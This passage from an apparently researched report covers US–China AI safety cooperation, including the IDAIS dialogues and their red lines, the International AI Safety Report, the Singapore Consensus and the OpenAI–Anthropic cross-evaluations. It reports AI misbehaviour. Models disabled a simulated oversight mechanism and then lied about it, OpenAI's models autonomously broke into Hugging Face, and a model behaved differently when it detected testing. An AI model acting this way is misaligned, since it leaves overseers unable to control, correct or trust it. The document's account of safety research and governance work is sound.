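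Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the first-hand account of the response. The security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), on its own machines. The team finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days, without sending stolen credentials or attack data outside the company.

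Later accounts gave the Chinese model a larger role than Hugging Face did. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used it to detect the attack, and TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* credited it with containing the intruder. Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 only for the forensic analysis, after a separate monitoring system had detected the attack. That analysis may well have helped staff contain the damage, but the staff themselves closed the security holes and rebuilt the affected machines.

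*中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), an essay by a Tsinghua scholar first published in *Foreign Policy*, cites the incident as a reason for international cooperation when AI systems fail. The incident is better evidence for the value of open weights, because Zhipu had already released the model and Hugging Face could use it without asking anyone in Beijing for help.

American policy could narrow this channel. Xiao notes that US officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese and open-weight models. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their computer systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Universities should still be free to experiment on DeepSeek's models, but the order could make such work harder for government scientists.

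### What a download leaves out

A paper rarely contains everything its authors learned. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often depends on small technical choices, and researchers seldom publish all the settings that failed. Managing annotators also takes experience. For BeaverTails, a quality-control department checked the crowdworkers' labels and talked regularly with the researchers about how to judge difficult cases. Another group can download the labels, but it has no access to those conversations. Such know-how usually spreads when people move between organizations. Dario Amodei, for example, co-wrote the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

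Open weights are also only part of a model. Meta released LLaMA without its training data, so for one part of their training Dai and colleagues had to use Stanford's Alpaca data instead of the original data they would have preferred.

The strongest closed models are harder still to study. Outsiders can send them questions and sometimes train them further, but can't inspect their internal workings. An Anthropic researcher can therefore look inside a model from Hangzhou but not OpenAI's leading models, though both companies are based in San Francisco. Experiments on open models may be a poor guide to the closed ones. After the insecure-code training, Betley and colleagues found almost no broad misalignment in weaker models, but rates of about 20 percent in GPT-4o and 50 percent in the newer GPT-4.1. A researcher testing only a small open model could have missed the problem.

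Using a rival's model isn't strictly collaboration, since the Massachusetts team could have written its paper without anyone at Peking University knowing about it. This makes the exchange hard to disrupt. Boycotts and visa refusals can't delete files that people have already downloaded, though a developer can decide not to release its next model.

Open publication also leaves each side free not to act on the other's findings. Casademunt and colleagues published their code and transcripts, which Alibaba's engineers could use to make Qwen more truthful. But Chinese content rules give them good reason not to do so on the subjects the study covered.

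## Closed meetings of Chinese and Western scientists

Since 2023, senior scientists from China and the West have met privately to try to agree on what governments and AI developers should do about the dangers of advanced AI. Each meeting ends with a signed statement. The series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), is probably the best-known Track II dialogue on the subject.

### How a meeting works

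Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The nonprofit FAR.AI organised the meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and Britain's Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which grew out of FAR.AI, now runs the series and usually co-hosts with a local institution.

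Private foundations pay for most unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. China Focus lists the Berggruen Institute, the Minderoo Foundation and Open Philanthropy among the main donors. The Safe AI Forum accepts no money from corporate AI labs.

The meetings last two to four days. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants spent the first day on research plans and possible regulation, and agreed on a text. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories for the first statement and 32 for the fourth. Most are professors or heads of institutes. A few work for companies, and some are former officials, such as Fu Ying, once a Chinese vice foreign minister, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

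The organisers publish the statement in English and Chinese, the signatories' names and a short account of the topics, but not who argued for what or why anyone declined to sign. According to Tsinghua AIR, the university institute that Zhang founded, more than 20 experts attended the first meeting and only some signed. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the 2025 meeting that his laboratory co-hosted, but his name isn't on the list. The "consensus" is therefore among the signatories, who may be fewer than the attendees.

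In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that experts need private places to disagree openly without worrying that taking part will harm their employers or make their next trip abroad harder.

### The five statements

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023 and released its statement on 31 October, just before the Bletchley summit. The full text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories warned that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They wanted governments to monitor large data centres, require independent audits, and register all models above a certain capability, including open-source copies. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

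In Beijing the scientists drew up a list of things that no AI system should do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that "unduly" increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
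- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The signatories put the burden of proof on developers. They also proposed that access to global markets should depend on a country's rules passing an international audit.

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with how to enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. The signatories wanted early-warning thresholds set below the red lines. If a model crossed one, its developer would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe. Independent experts might have to approve it before training could continue. The signatories also wanted research into how states could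 check each other's claims, for example through audits or mechanisms built into AI chips. American and Soviet scientists had worked on the same kind of problem in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear explosions.

Two versions of the Venice text are in circulation. In the version Gardels printed, funding for safety and verification research should eventually reach a third of AI research and development funding. In the other, the target is only "a significant fraction", but the safety case has to be a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. It isn't clear which version came later. The differences suggest that the group had trouble settling how much funding to ask for and what standard of proof to require.

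The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 came closest to alignment research. Its subject was deception, and the signatories wrote that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that earlier statements had treated such risks mostly as future ones. The signatories asked for safety tests before release, monitoring afterwards, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

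In London in April 2026, the group turned from misalignment to misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the group's statement in both languages. The signatories predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models, so the defenders could fix weaknesses before everyone else got the same tools. For biology, they proposed compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, and removing the most dangerous data before anyone trains an open-weight model on it.

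The London statement mentions loss of control only briefly, as one of the future risks. The change of subject probably made agreement easier. Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation between the two governments, since terrorists and criminals threaten both. But the change also took the scientists further from the question of how to make a model do what people intend.

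### How precise the requests became

The Oxford signatories wanted "clear red lines" but did not say where to draw them. They did say that operators should immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. In Beijing, the group specified the red lines but did not call for automatic shutdown.

Cyberattacks are the easiest subject to follow from one statement to another, because the Beijing and London groups both proposed a limit.

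| | Beijing, March 2024 | London, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the limit lies | A system can carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | A capability threshold that governments and developers have yet to set |
| What happens at the limit | Regulators prevent the system's development and use | Developers test the model before release and delay wider access if necessary |
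| How to make it binding | National rules, international audits and conditions on market access | A "legal compact" in addition to voluntary promises |

The London signatories described what a developer should do more precisely, but were vaguer about when to do it. The Beijing line gives no figure for "serious" losses, although it looks firmer. OpenAI's models acted on their own when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody could use the Beijing text to decide whether they had done enough damage to cross the line.

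The London group also had less reason to propose a ban. Its members wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. A strict ban might have covered products that companies were already running, so the group focused on who should get access and when. This request is more practical, but it is also a retreat from the idea that no such system should exist.

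The Chinese and English texts don't always match either. In the English version of the Oxford statement, AI "may" pose an existential risk, but in the Chinese version it will. The English text calls AI safety a "global public good", an economist's term for something that benefits everyone, while the Chinese text calls it a common interest of the world. The Chinese version of the Venice statement uses the economic term.

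Some differences between the English and Chinese texts of the London statement affect its meaning more. The English text defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. The Chinese text defines them as actors without government authorisation, which seems to exclude a private hacking group working for a state. The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. These differences may just be the result of hurried translation, but an official in Beijing who accepted the Chinese text and one in Washington who accepted the English text would have agreed to slightly different things.

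### Other unofficial channels

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. According to China Focus, there have been twelve rounds, with nearly 40 experts in the delegations. Like the London meeting, the dialogue has recently begun discussing non-state actors, the subject of a Brookings report this year. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, discusses the two sides' shared worries about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats.

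Smaller meetings keep people in touch between the large ones. On 10 March 2026 the Safe AI Forum held an afternoon workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai with research centres at Fudan and nearby Tongji University (Zhong, *Global AI Governance Workshop*, CGAIG, 2026). Nearly twenty people attended, mostly from universities and institutes, though one came from an AI-testing start-up that still operates in secret (Zhong, 2026). They compared national rules for frontier AI and discussed international coordination. The same month a Safe AI Forum delegation visited Yao's college at Tsinghua for a seminar on AI safety (Tsinghua IIIS, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026).

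Some visits deal directly with alignment. In April 2026, three researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing how people might lose control of AI. Their paper *Ahead of Beijing* concludes that there is a basis for structured dialogue on the subject.

The International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net) is meant to be more permanent. Its co-chairs, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, launched it in November 2025. The network belongs to an alliance of scientific organisations linked to the Belt and Road, China's international investment and infrastructure programme. Its members plan to meet regularly and write scientific reports together.

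AIR Net has a different balance of members from IDAIS. Its paper *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) lists 30 expert members, of whom 20 work at institutions in mainland China and none works at an American university or AI company. The network includes a professor in Moscow and members originally from Brazil, Kenya and Turkey, so it reaches researchers whom a dialogue between China and the West would miss. Its founding statement is much more general than those of IDAIS. In it, the network asks researchers to be neutral, warn of risks and inform the public, but proposes no red lines or tests.

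Outside events can set back unofficial talks. Chinese think tanks and technology companies held informal talks with Americans before the presidents' summit in September 2026. Participants on both sides worried that people could lose control of very powerful AI systems. Then Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that called for American laboratories to slow down while the United States preserved its lead over China. Xiao, whose institute had joined the talks, said that Chinese safety experts were disappointed and that there now seemed to be less room for cooperation than they had expected.

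### Did anyone act on the proposals?

The organisers reported that Chinese officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. China Focus argues more broadly that the meetings have influence because the scientists who attend also advise their governments. Neither point shows that a meeting changed a government's policy, so it is more useful to check whether the proposals appear in later texts.

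The closest match is a framework for managing risks from advanced AI that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research, among other dangers. The framework covers most of the Beijing list and uses the two-level approach of the Venice statement. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against these red lines and indicators.

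There are also personal links. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, signed the one in Shanghai. The framework came out within days of the Shanghai meeting, too soon to be a result of it, but the earlier meetings may well have contributed. However, Western companies had already published similar frameworks, and the Venice signatories acknowledged building on them, so the Shanghai laboratory could have got the idea from the meetings or from the companies. Its director had also proposed warning lines and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing meeting but before the one in Venice.

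The companies' promises include much less of the scientists' programme. Seventeen Chinese companies made a set of voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025. Two staff members of the government-linked institute that promotes the commitments signed the Shanghai statement, so the organisers had reached the right people. The companies promised measures such as safety teams, testing and participation in international dialogue, but they did not promise to observe red lines or spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Concordia AI recorded that one sympathetic expert at a Shanghai forum in 2024 suggested a smaller share, 10 percent.

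Some official Chinese positions predate the scientists' Oxford statement, so the statement could not have prompted them. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments. The scientists at Ditchley Park asked for rapid shutdown procedures three months later. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, which urged countries to prevent AI risks together, also came out before the Oxford statement.

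The term "public good" can also carry different meanings. The Venice signatories used it for AI safety. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, applies it to AI itself, which supports China's argument that poorer countries should share in the technology. The plan still includes shared safety testing, emergency response and exchange of information on threats, all close to the Venice proposals. But the Chinese government issued it through the Shanghai AI conference and named no body to carry it out.

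A wider change in Chinese opinion may explain both the meetings and the policies. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in August 2024 that Chinese discussion of AI safety had shifted significantly over the previous two years, a period that began before IDAIS did. It later described the creation of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophe. It sees this as evidence that ideas about safety can spread between political systems. If so, IDAIS was one of several routes, and people such as Yao and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan used several at once.

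In the United States, events seem to have influenced policy more than the scientists' statements did. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, report that the administration was considering government reviews of new models before release, much as the London group had asked. They attribute this to alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos. They also credit the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the official talks of May 2024. This kind of influence is more believable, because officials can learn from such a dialogue what the other side is willing to discuss. In September 2026 the United States also proposed a system for notifying China of dangerous AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The Venice signatories had wanted incident reporting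 too, but no public evidence links their statement to the proposal.

The scientists have had better access to Chinese leaders than to American ones. All five meetings took place outside the United States. During the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, met Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary and a member of the national Politburo (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC*, 2025). The organisers' accounts of the first four meetings mention no similar meeting with serving American officials. China Focus adds that the Americans who attend such dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI mostly work in separate circles.

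### Who takes part, and what they can say

The same senior people keep returning. Six people signed all of the first four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two organisers, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed an earlier statement. The organisers describe the series as a gathering of senior scientists, and that seniority helps the group get meetings with people like Chen. Returning members can also build on earlier texts, as the Venice group did with the red lines. However, agreement among people who already agreed is weak evidence of opinion in either country's research community.

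Few of the signatories build frontier models. The first four lists include Sam Bowman of Anthropic, ByteDance's head of research, two leaders of Zhipu AI and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, but nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Gardels sees the scientists' lack of a stake in the race as a source of moral authority. Moral authority helps when the group sets goals, but less with the details of a safety case, which require people who know how companies train and test their models. The organisers have tried to reach companies after the meetings by presenting the Beijing and Shanghai statements to Chinese executives.

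The dialogues have also produced texts rather than experiments. It is partly unfair to fault IDAIS for this, since FAR.AI's stated aims for the first meeting were to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform governments and prepare for further cooperation. But in Beijing the signatories called for visiting researcher programmes and technical workshops, through which people from both sides could do alignment work together.

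It is harder to judge how freely the Chinese participants speak. Some work for bodies with close government ties, so the doubt about Chinese co-authors of position papers applies here too. But in 2023 Yao, Zhang and others endorsed compulsory registration and outside audits and signed a warning about human extinction, when the government was speaking in much more general terms about preventing risks. They were evidently not just repeating official policy, though they may have known what officials would tolerate.

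The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements leave out censorship and both governments' military use of AI, which may be a clearer sign of the meetings' limits. Chinese participants would have found it risky to sign a text about censorship, and Americans with government or company ties might have been no more willing to sign one about their own armed forces.

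## Jointly written assessments and research agendas

The statements from the closed dialogues are short and consist mostly of recommendations to governments and companies. Many of the scientists involved have also worked on two much longer technical texts. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises what researchers know about advanced AI and its risks, and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists what they should study next. People at American and Chinese institutions helped to produce both, which takes more work than signing a short statement.

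### How the International AI Safety Report is made

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a report and gave him a secretariat in its AI safety institute, according to the UK government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team also issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025. Bengio (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* that a yearly report could not keep up with changes that sometimes took only weeks.

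The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the procedure for the first edition:

1. The chair chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts.
3. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to agreement.
4. If they fail, the chair decides. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

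Companies and civil society groups also review drafts. No government has a veto, so the writers can discuss a disputed subject such as loss of control without getting the US and Chinese governments to approve each sentence. But a government can easily treat the result as somebody else's opinion. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

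The rules also forbid policy recommendations and require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree. This probably makes it easier for people with government ties to take part. A professor at a Chinese state institution can comment on the evidence about deceptive models without endorsing compulsory registration of those models, which the Chinese signatories of the Oxford statement supported.

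### Who wrote and who commented

About 100 experts contributed to each edition of the International AI Safety Report. The panel for the first edition had places for 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries for the second edition; the United States is no longer among them.

The American government had taken part until then. Its first nominee, in 2024, was Saif Khan, an adviser to the commerce secretary, according to LBC's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*. In July 2025 the UK government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* still included Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed at the launch of the second edition that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final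 version. The Commerce Department gave no explanation, so it is unclear whether officials objected to the content or were withdrawing from international agreements more generally.

American scientists still helped write the 2026 edition, including researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT, so it lost little expertise when the US government stopped supporting it. But the Report exists to inform governments, and it no longer has the support of one of the two that matter most for frontier AI.

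China's nominee in both 2024 and 2025 was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also belongs to a national committee on AI governance, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi ZENG* (2025). Three other people at Chinese organisations had named roles in the 2026 edition. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were two of the 24 senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was the only one of the 33 writers under Bengio who worked for an organisation in China. Chinese experts therefore had much more opportunity to comment on the text than to write it.

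Companies were also unevenly represented. Bengio and colleagues thank 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They list none of China's leading developers, although they discuss models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

### Wording a disputed finding

The 2026 edition uses "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems start operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Its main finding is that current systems show "early signs of relevant capabilities" but are not yet capable enough to escape control.

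The two halves of that finding rest on different evidence. The early signs come mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The reassuring half is based on what models failed to do. For example, agents lost track of their progress on long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers to copy themselves onto.

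The writers give three conditions for a future loss of control instead of a probability. A system would need to be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. They record that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They conclude that the likelihood of losing control is uncertain and that the severity could be extreme. Experts on both sides can accept this wording, but it does little to help officials decide how much to spend on prevention.

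The finding was also soon out of date. It relied on evidence published before December 2025, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, published an analysis of the incident. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio as saying that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

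The UN panel, however, set a lower threshold, defining loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People eventually stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, so it would not meet the February definition, which requires that control be nearly impossible to regain. The two assessments therefore differ partly because they define loss of control differently. Even so, the February judgement that current systems lack the necessary abilities is harder to defend after July.

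The UN panel is becoming a second forum for the same kind of work. It has 40 members, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Fudan University notes that two are from China: Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Haitao Song, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven areas, including human rights, child safety and the economy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio's team had already narrowed the 2026 Report to risks at the frontier, partly to complement the UN's work, and dropped bias, privacy and copyright, and with them much of what AI ethics researchers study.

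### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. Many AI researchers were already in the city for the ICLR conference. An eight-member committee, including Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, had prepared a draft. It drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and on research plans from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British safety institute and others. Participants commented on the draft over several rounds, in person and in writing.

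The result, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divides the research into three areas:

- **Assessing risk.** Researchers need better tests of what a system can and tends to do, more precise and repeatable measurements, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Building trustworthy systems.** Developers have to specify how a system should behave, design it to behave that way and check whether they succeeded. Song and colleagues distinguish "did I build the right system?" from "did I build the system right?" A model could follow its specification perfectly and still fail the first question, because the specification left out something that users need.
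- **Monitoring and intervening after deployment.** This area covers watching a system in use, stopping or correcting it when necessary, and tracking how AI affects the wider world.

Alignment belongs mainly to the second area, but the boundaries depend on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is part of the design if the system is the whole product, but an external control if the system is only the language model.

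Attendance was unusually broad. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all had staff there. The list also gives Dan Hendrycks's affiliation as xAI, though the following year's list gives it as the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Tsinghua had eight people on the list, counting the two on the planning committee, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had two, including Yi Zeng. The British, French, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean safety institutes were represented, but the American institute was not on the list. Everyone contributed as an individual, so a researcher's name on the list does not commit their employer to anything.

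A second meeting followed on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The two lists of contributors show how the Chinese role changed.

| | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering or planning committee members at Chinese organisations | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Writing coordinators at Chinese organisations | None of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| Large Chinese technology companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
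| Large American AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
| US federal safety institute | Not listed | Not listed |

The most important change is that people working for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, helped to coordinate the drafting in 2026, when the year before they could only advise and comment. Concordia's Oskar Galeev was one of three lead writers, with Stephen Casper of Harvard and Sören Mindermann of Cambridge. Another notable change is that companies joined, including Huawei. Huawei is on two American restriction lists, but neither should prevent an American researcher from discussing a public research agenda with its staff.

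### What the second edition added

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because of the growing number of AI incidents. This area covers preparing hospitals, power grids and other parts of society for failures that developers do not prevent. The first edition treated resilience as one part of monitoring. The new emphasis is practical, but it moves attention away from making models behave well, much as the London dialogue moved from misalignment to misuse.

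Alignment problems make up more of the urgent list, however. One is evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Another is the use of AI to supervise AI. Developers increasingly rely on their own models for safety testing, so people need a way to check whether those models are trustworthy.

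In a separate discussion of open-weight models, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models and consider careful filtering of the training data the hardest safeguard for users to remove. They also want developers to test what an attacker could do by retraining a model for harmful purposes before releasing it. These priorities apply directly to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, whose researchers could now debate them in person with OpenAI's.

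A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. "Least privilege", for example, means that an agent gets only the access it needs for its task, and "interruptibility" means that people can stop it while it is working. The report uses information from leading developers about their safety practices and compares rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. This is a more concrete exchange than agreeing that agents are important, because a company can compare its safeguards with those of its competitors. The evidence is uneven, though, and the principles for several agents working together rest on early-stage research.

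### Areas of mutual interest

Both editions rely on an idea from Bucknall and colleagues' paper on cooperation between geopolitical rivals. Song and colleagues define an "area of mutual interest" as research or information that developers would benefit from sharing widely, even with competitors. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information. A crash hurts confidence in flying, and knowing how to avoid one gives neither company much of an advantage.

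The same reasoning applies to AI when a finding prevents serious accidents without making anyone's product much better. Song and colleagues' first example is a risk threshold, a measured level of danger at which a developer has to act. If OpenAI works out how to tell whether a model can substantially help with cyberattacks, it loses little by sharing the method with Alibaba, and an attack with Alibaba's model could hurt OpenAI's customers too. Other examples include standards for managing risk and some methods for verifying that a developer is keeping its promises. It is harder to judge how safe each kind of work is to share, and in 2026 the writers made an explicit exception for sensitive intellectual property.

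They also changed the definition from things that developers would want to share out of self-interest, in 2025, to things on which developers could collaborate with "minimal downside risks", in 2026. The newer claim is weaker, because a company can face little risk from sharing a test and still choose not to, since preparing it for outsiders takes staff time.

The comparison with aircraft manufacturers has a similar weakness. Regulators require them to report many safety problems, and independent investigators examine crashes, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. The example of Boeing and Airbus therefore shows that competitors can share safety information when the law and their customers demand it, but not that they would do so unprompted.

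### Why Singapore could host

Singapore has some practical advantages as a host. Neither side needs the other's visa to go there, and in 2025 ICLR had already brought many researchers to the city. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, supplied staff to organise both meetings and coordinate the drafting. One of its senior officials, Denise Wong, was also Singapore's nominee to the panel of the *International AI Safety Report*.

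Singapore also has little to gain from favouring one side. It has no company competing for the lead in frontier AI, so laboratories can discuss their safety methods there without informing a local competitor. But its businesses and government buy AI from abroad and would suffer from accidents with either country's models. A larger host with frontier ambitions would find it harder to appear impartial.

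The organisers presented safety in terms both sides could accept. Song and colleagues write that a trusted ecosystem lets people "embrace AI with confidence" and leaves the most room for innovation. This framing fits the American administration's priorities better than a call for restraint would. Brookings reports that a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth at a UN meeting in the summer of 2026. The framing also fits Beijing's wish to spread AI through the economy. Singapore gains standing from its role, and its government calls the Consensus "a significant international milestone" in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's website.

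A small host country cannot make a large state attend. Staff from American companies came to both meetings, but the US federal safety institute is on neither attendance list.

### What followed

The *International AI Safety Report* has circulated widely. The British government published the first edition's executive summary in Chinese and other languages, and Yao praised the interim version in a UK government press release as "timely and authoritative". China Daily covered the second edition at its release. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the findings and names Australia's adviser. None of this shows that a government changed a policy because of the Report. The Report makes no recommendations, so later laws can't be compared with its proposals, as they can with the red lines from Beijing.

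Before the summit in India in February 2026, Bengio told Transformer, an AI news site, that he did not expect treaties but that such events help countries coordinate informally. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), including Bengio, are more critical in a later briefing, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They argue that the summits at which governments receive the Report have limited long-term influence because each host sets its own agenda and there is no permanent secretariat.

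The Report's clearest effect has been on the Singapore Consensus, which took its overall structure and some of its content from the Report. But the two texts also agree partly because they share contributors. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang worked on both in 2026, as did Casper, Mindermann and Ben Bucknall, who led a chapter of the Report.

The Consensus has led to a second meeting, a revised text and the companion report on agents. No one has publicly credited it with a joint American–Chinese experiment, research fund or benchmark. After more than a year, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still say they hope it will influence research funding.

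A project by the Singaporean and Korean safety institutes shows what new joint research would look like. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the two tested whether AI agents can complete routine office tasks without leaking private data. They had to agree on the tasks, run the agents and interpret the results together, and they learned something new to both. The Consensus lists similar tests as a priority, but a laboratory in Shanghai and one in San Francisco can each run them alone. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, writing the Consensus was collaboration, but research on its priorities has so far been coordination at most.

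The 2026 text also argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This is a reason not to expect too much from an agreed research agenda.

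## Rival companies testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran misalignment evaluations on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. These evaluations test whether a model deceives, resists correction, flatters users or helps with harm in simulated situations. The exercise is the clearest example so far of cross-testing between companies that sell competing products. Staff of both companies had contributed to the Singapore Consensus that spring, but in this exercise each company let a rival look for faults in its models and publish what it found.

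### Who tested what

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. These were the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI (2025) describes OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also tested its own models for comparison. Both companies have since released many newer models, so the findings reflect the models available in mid-2025.

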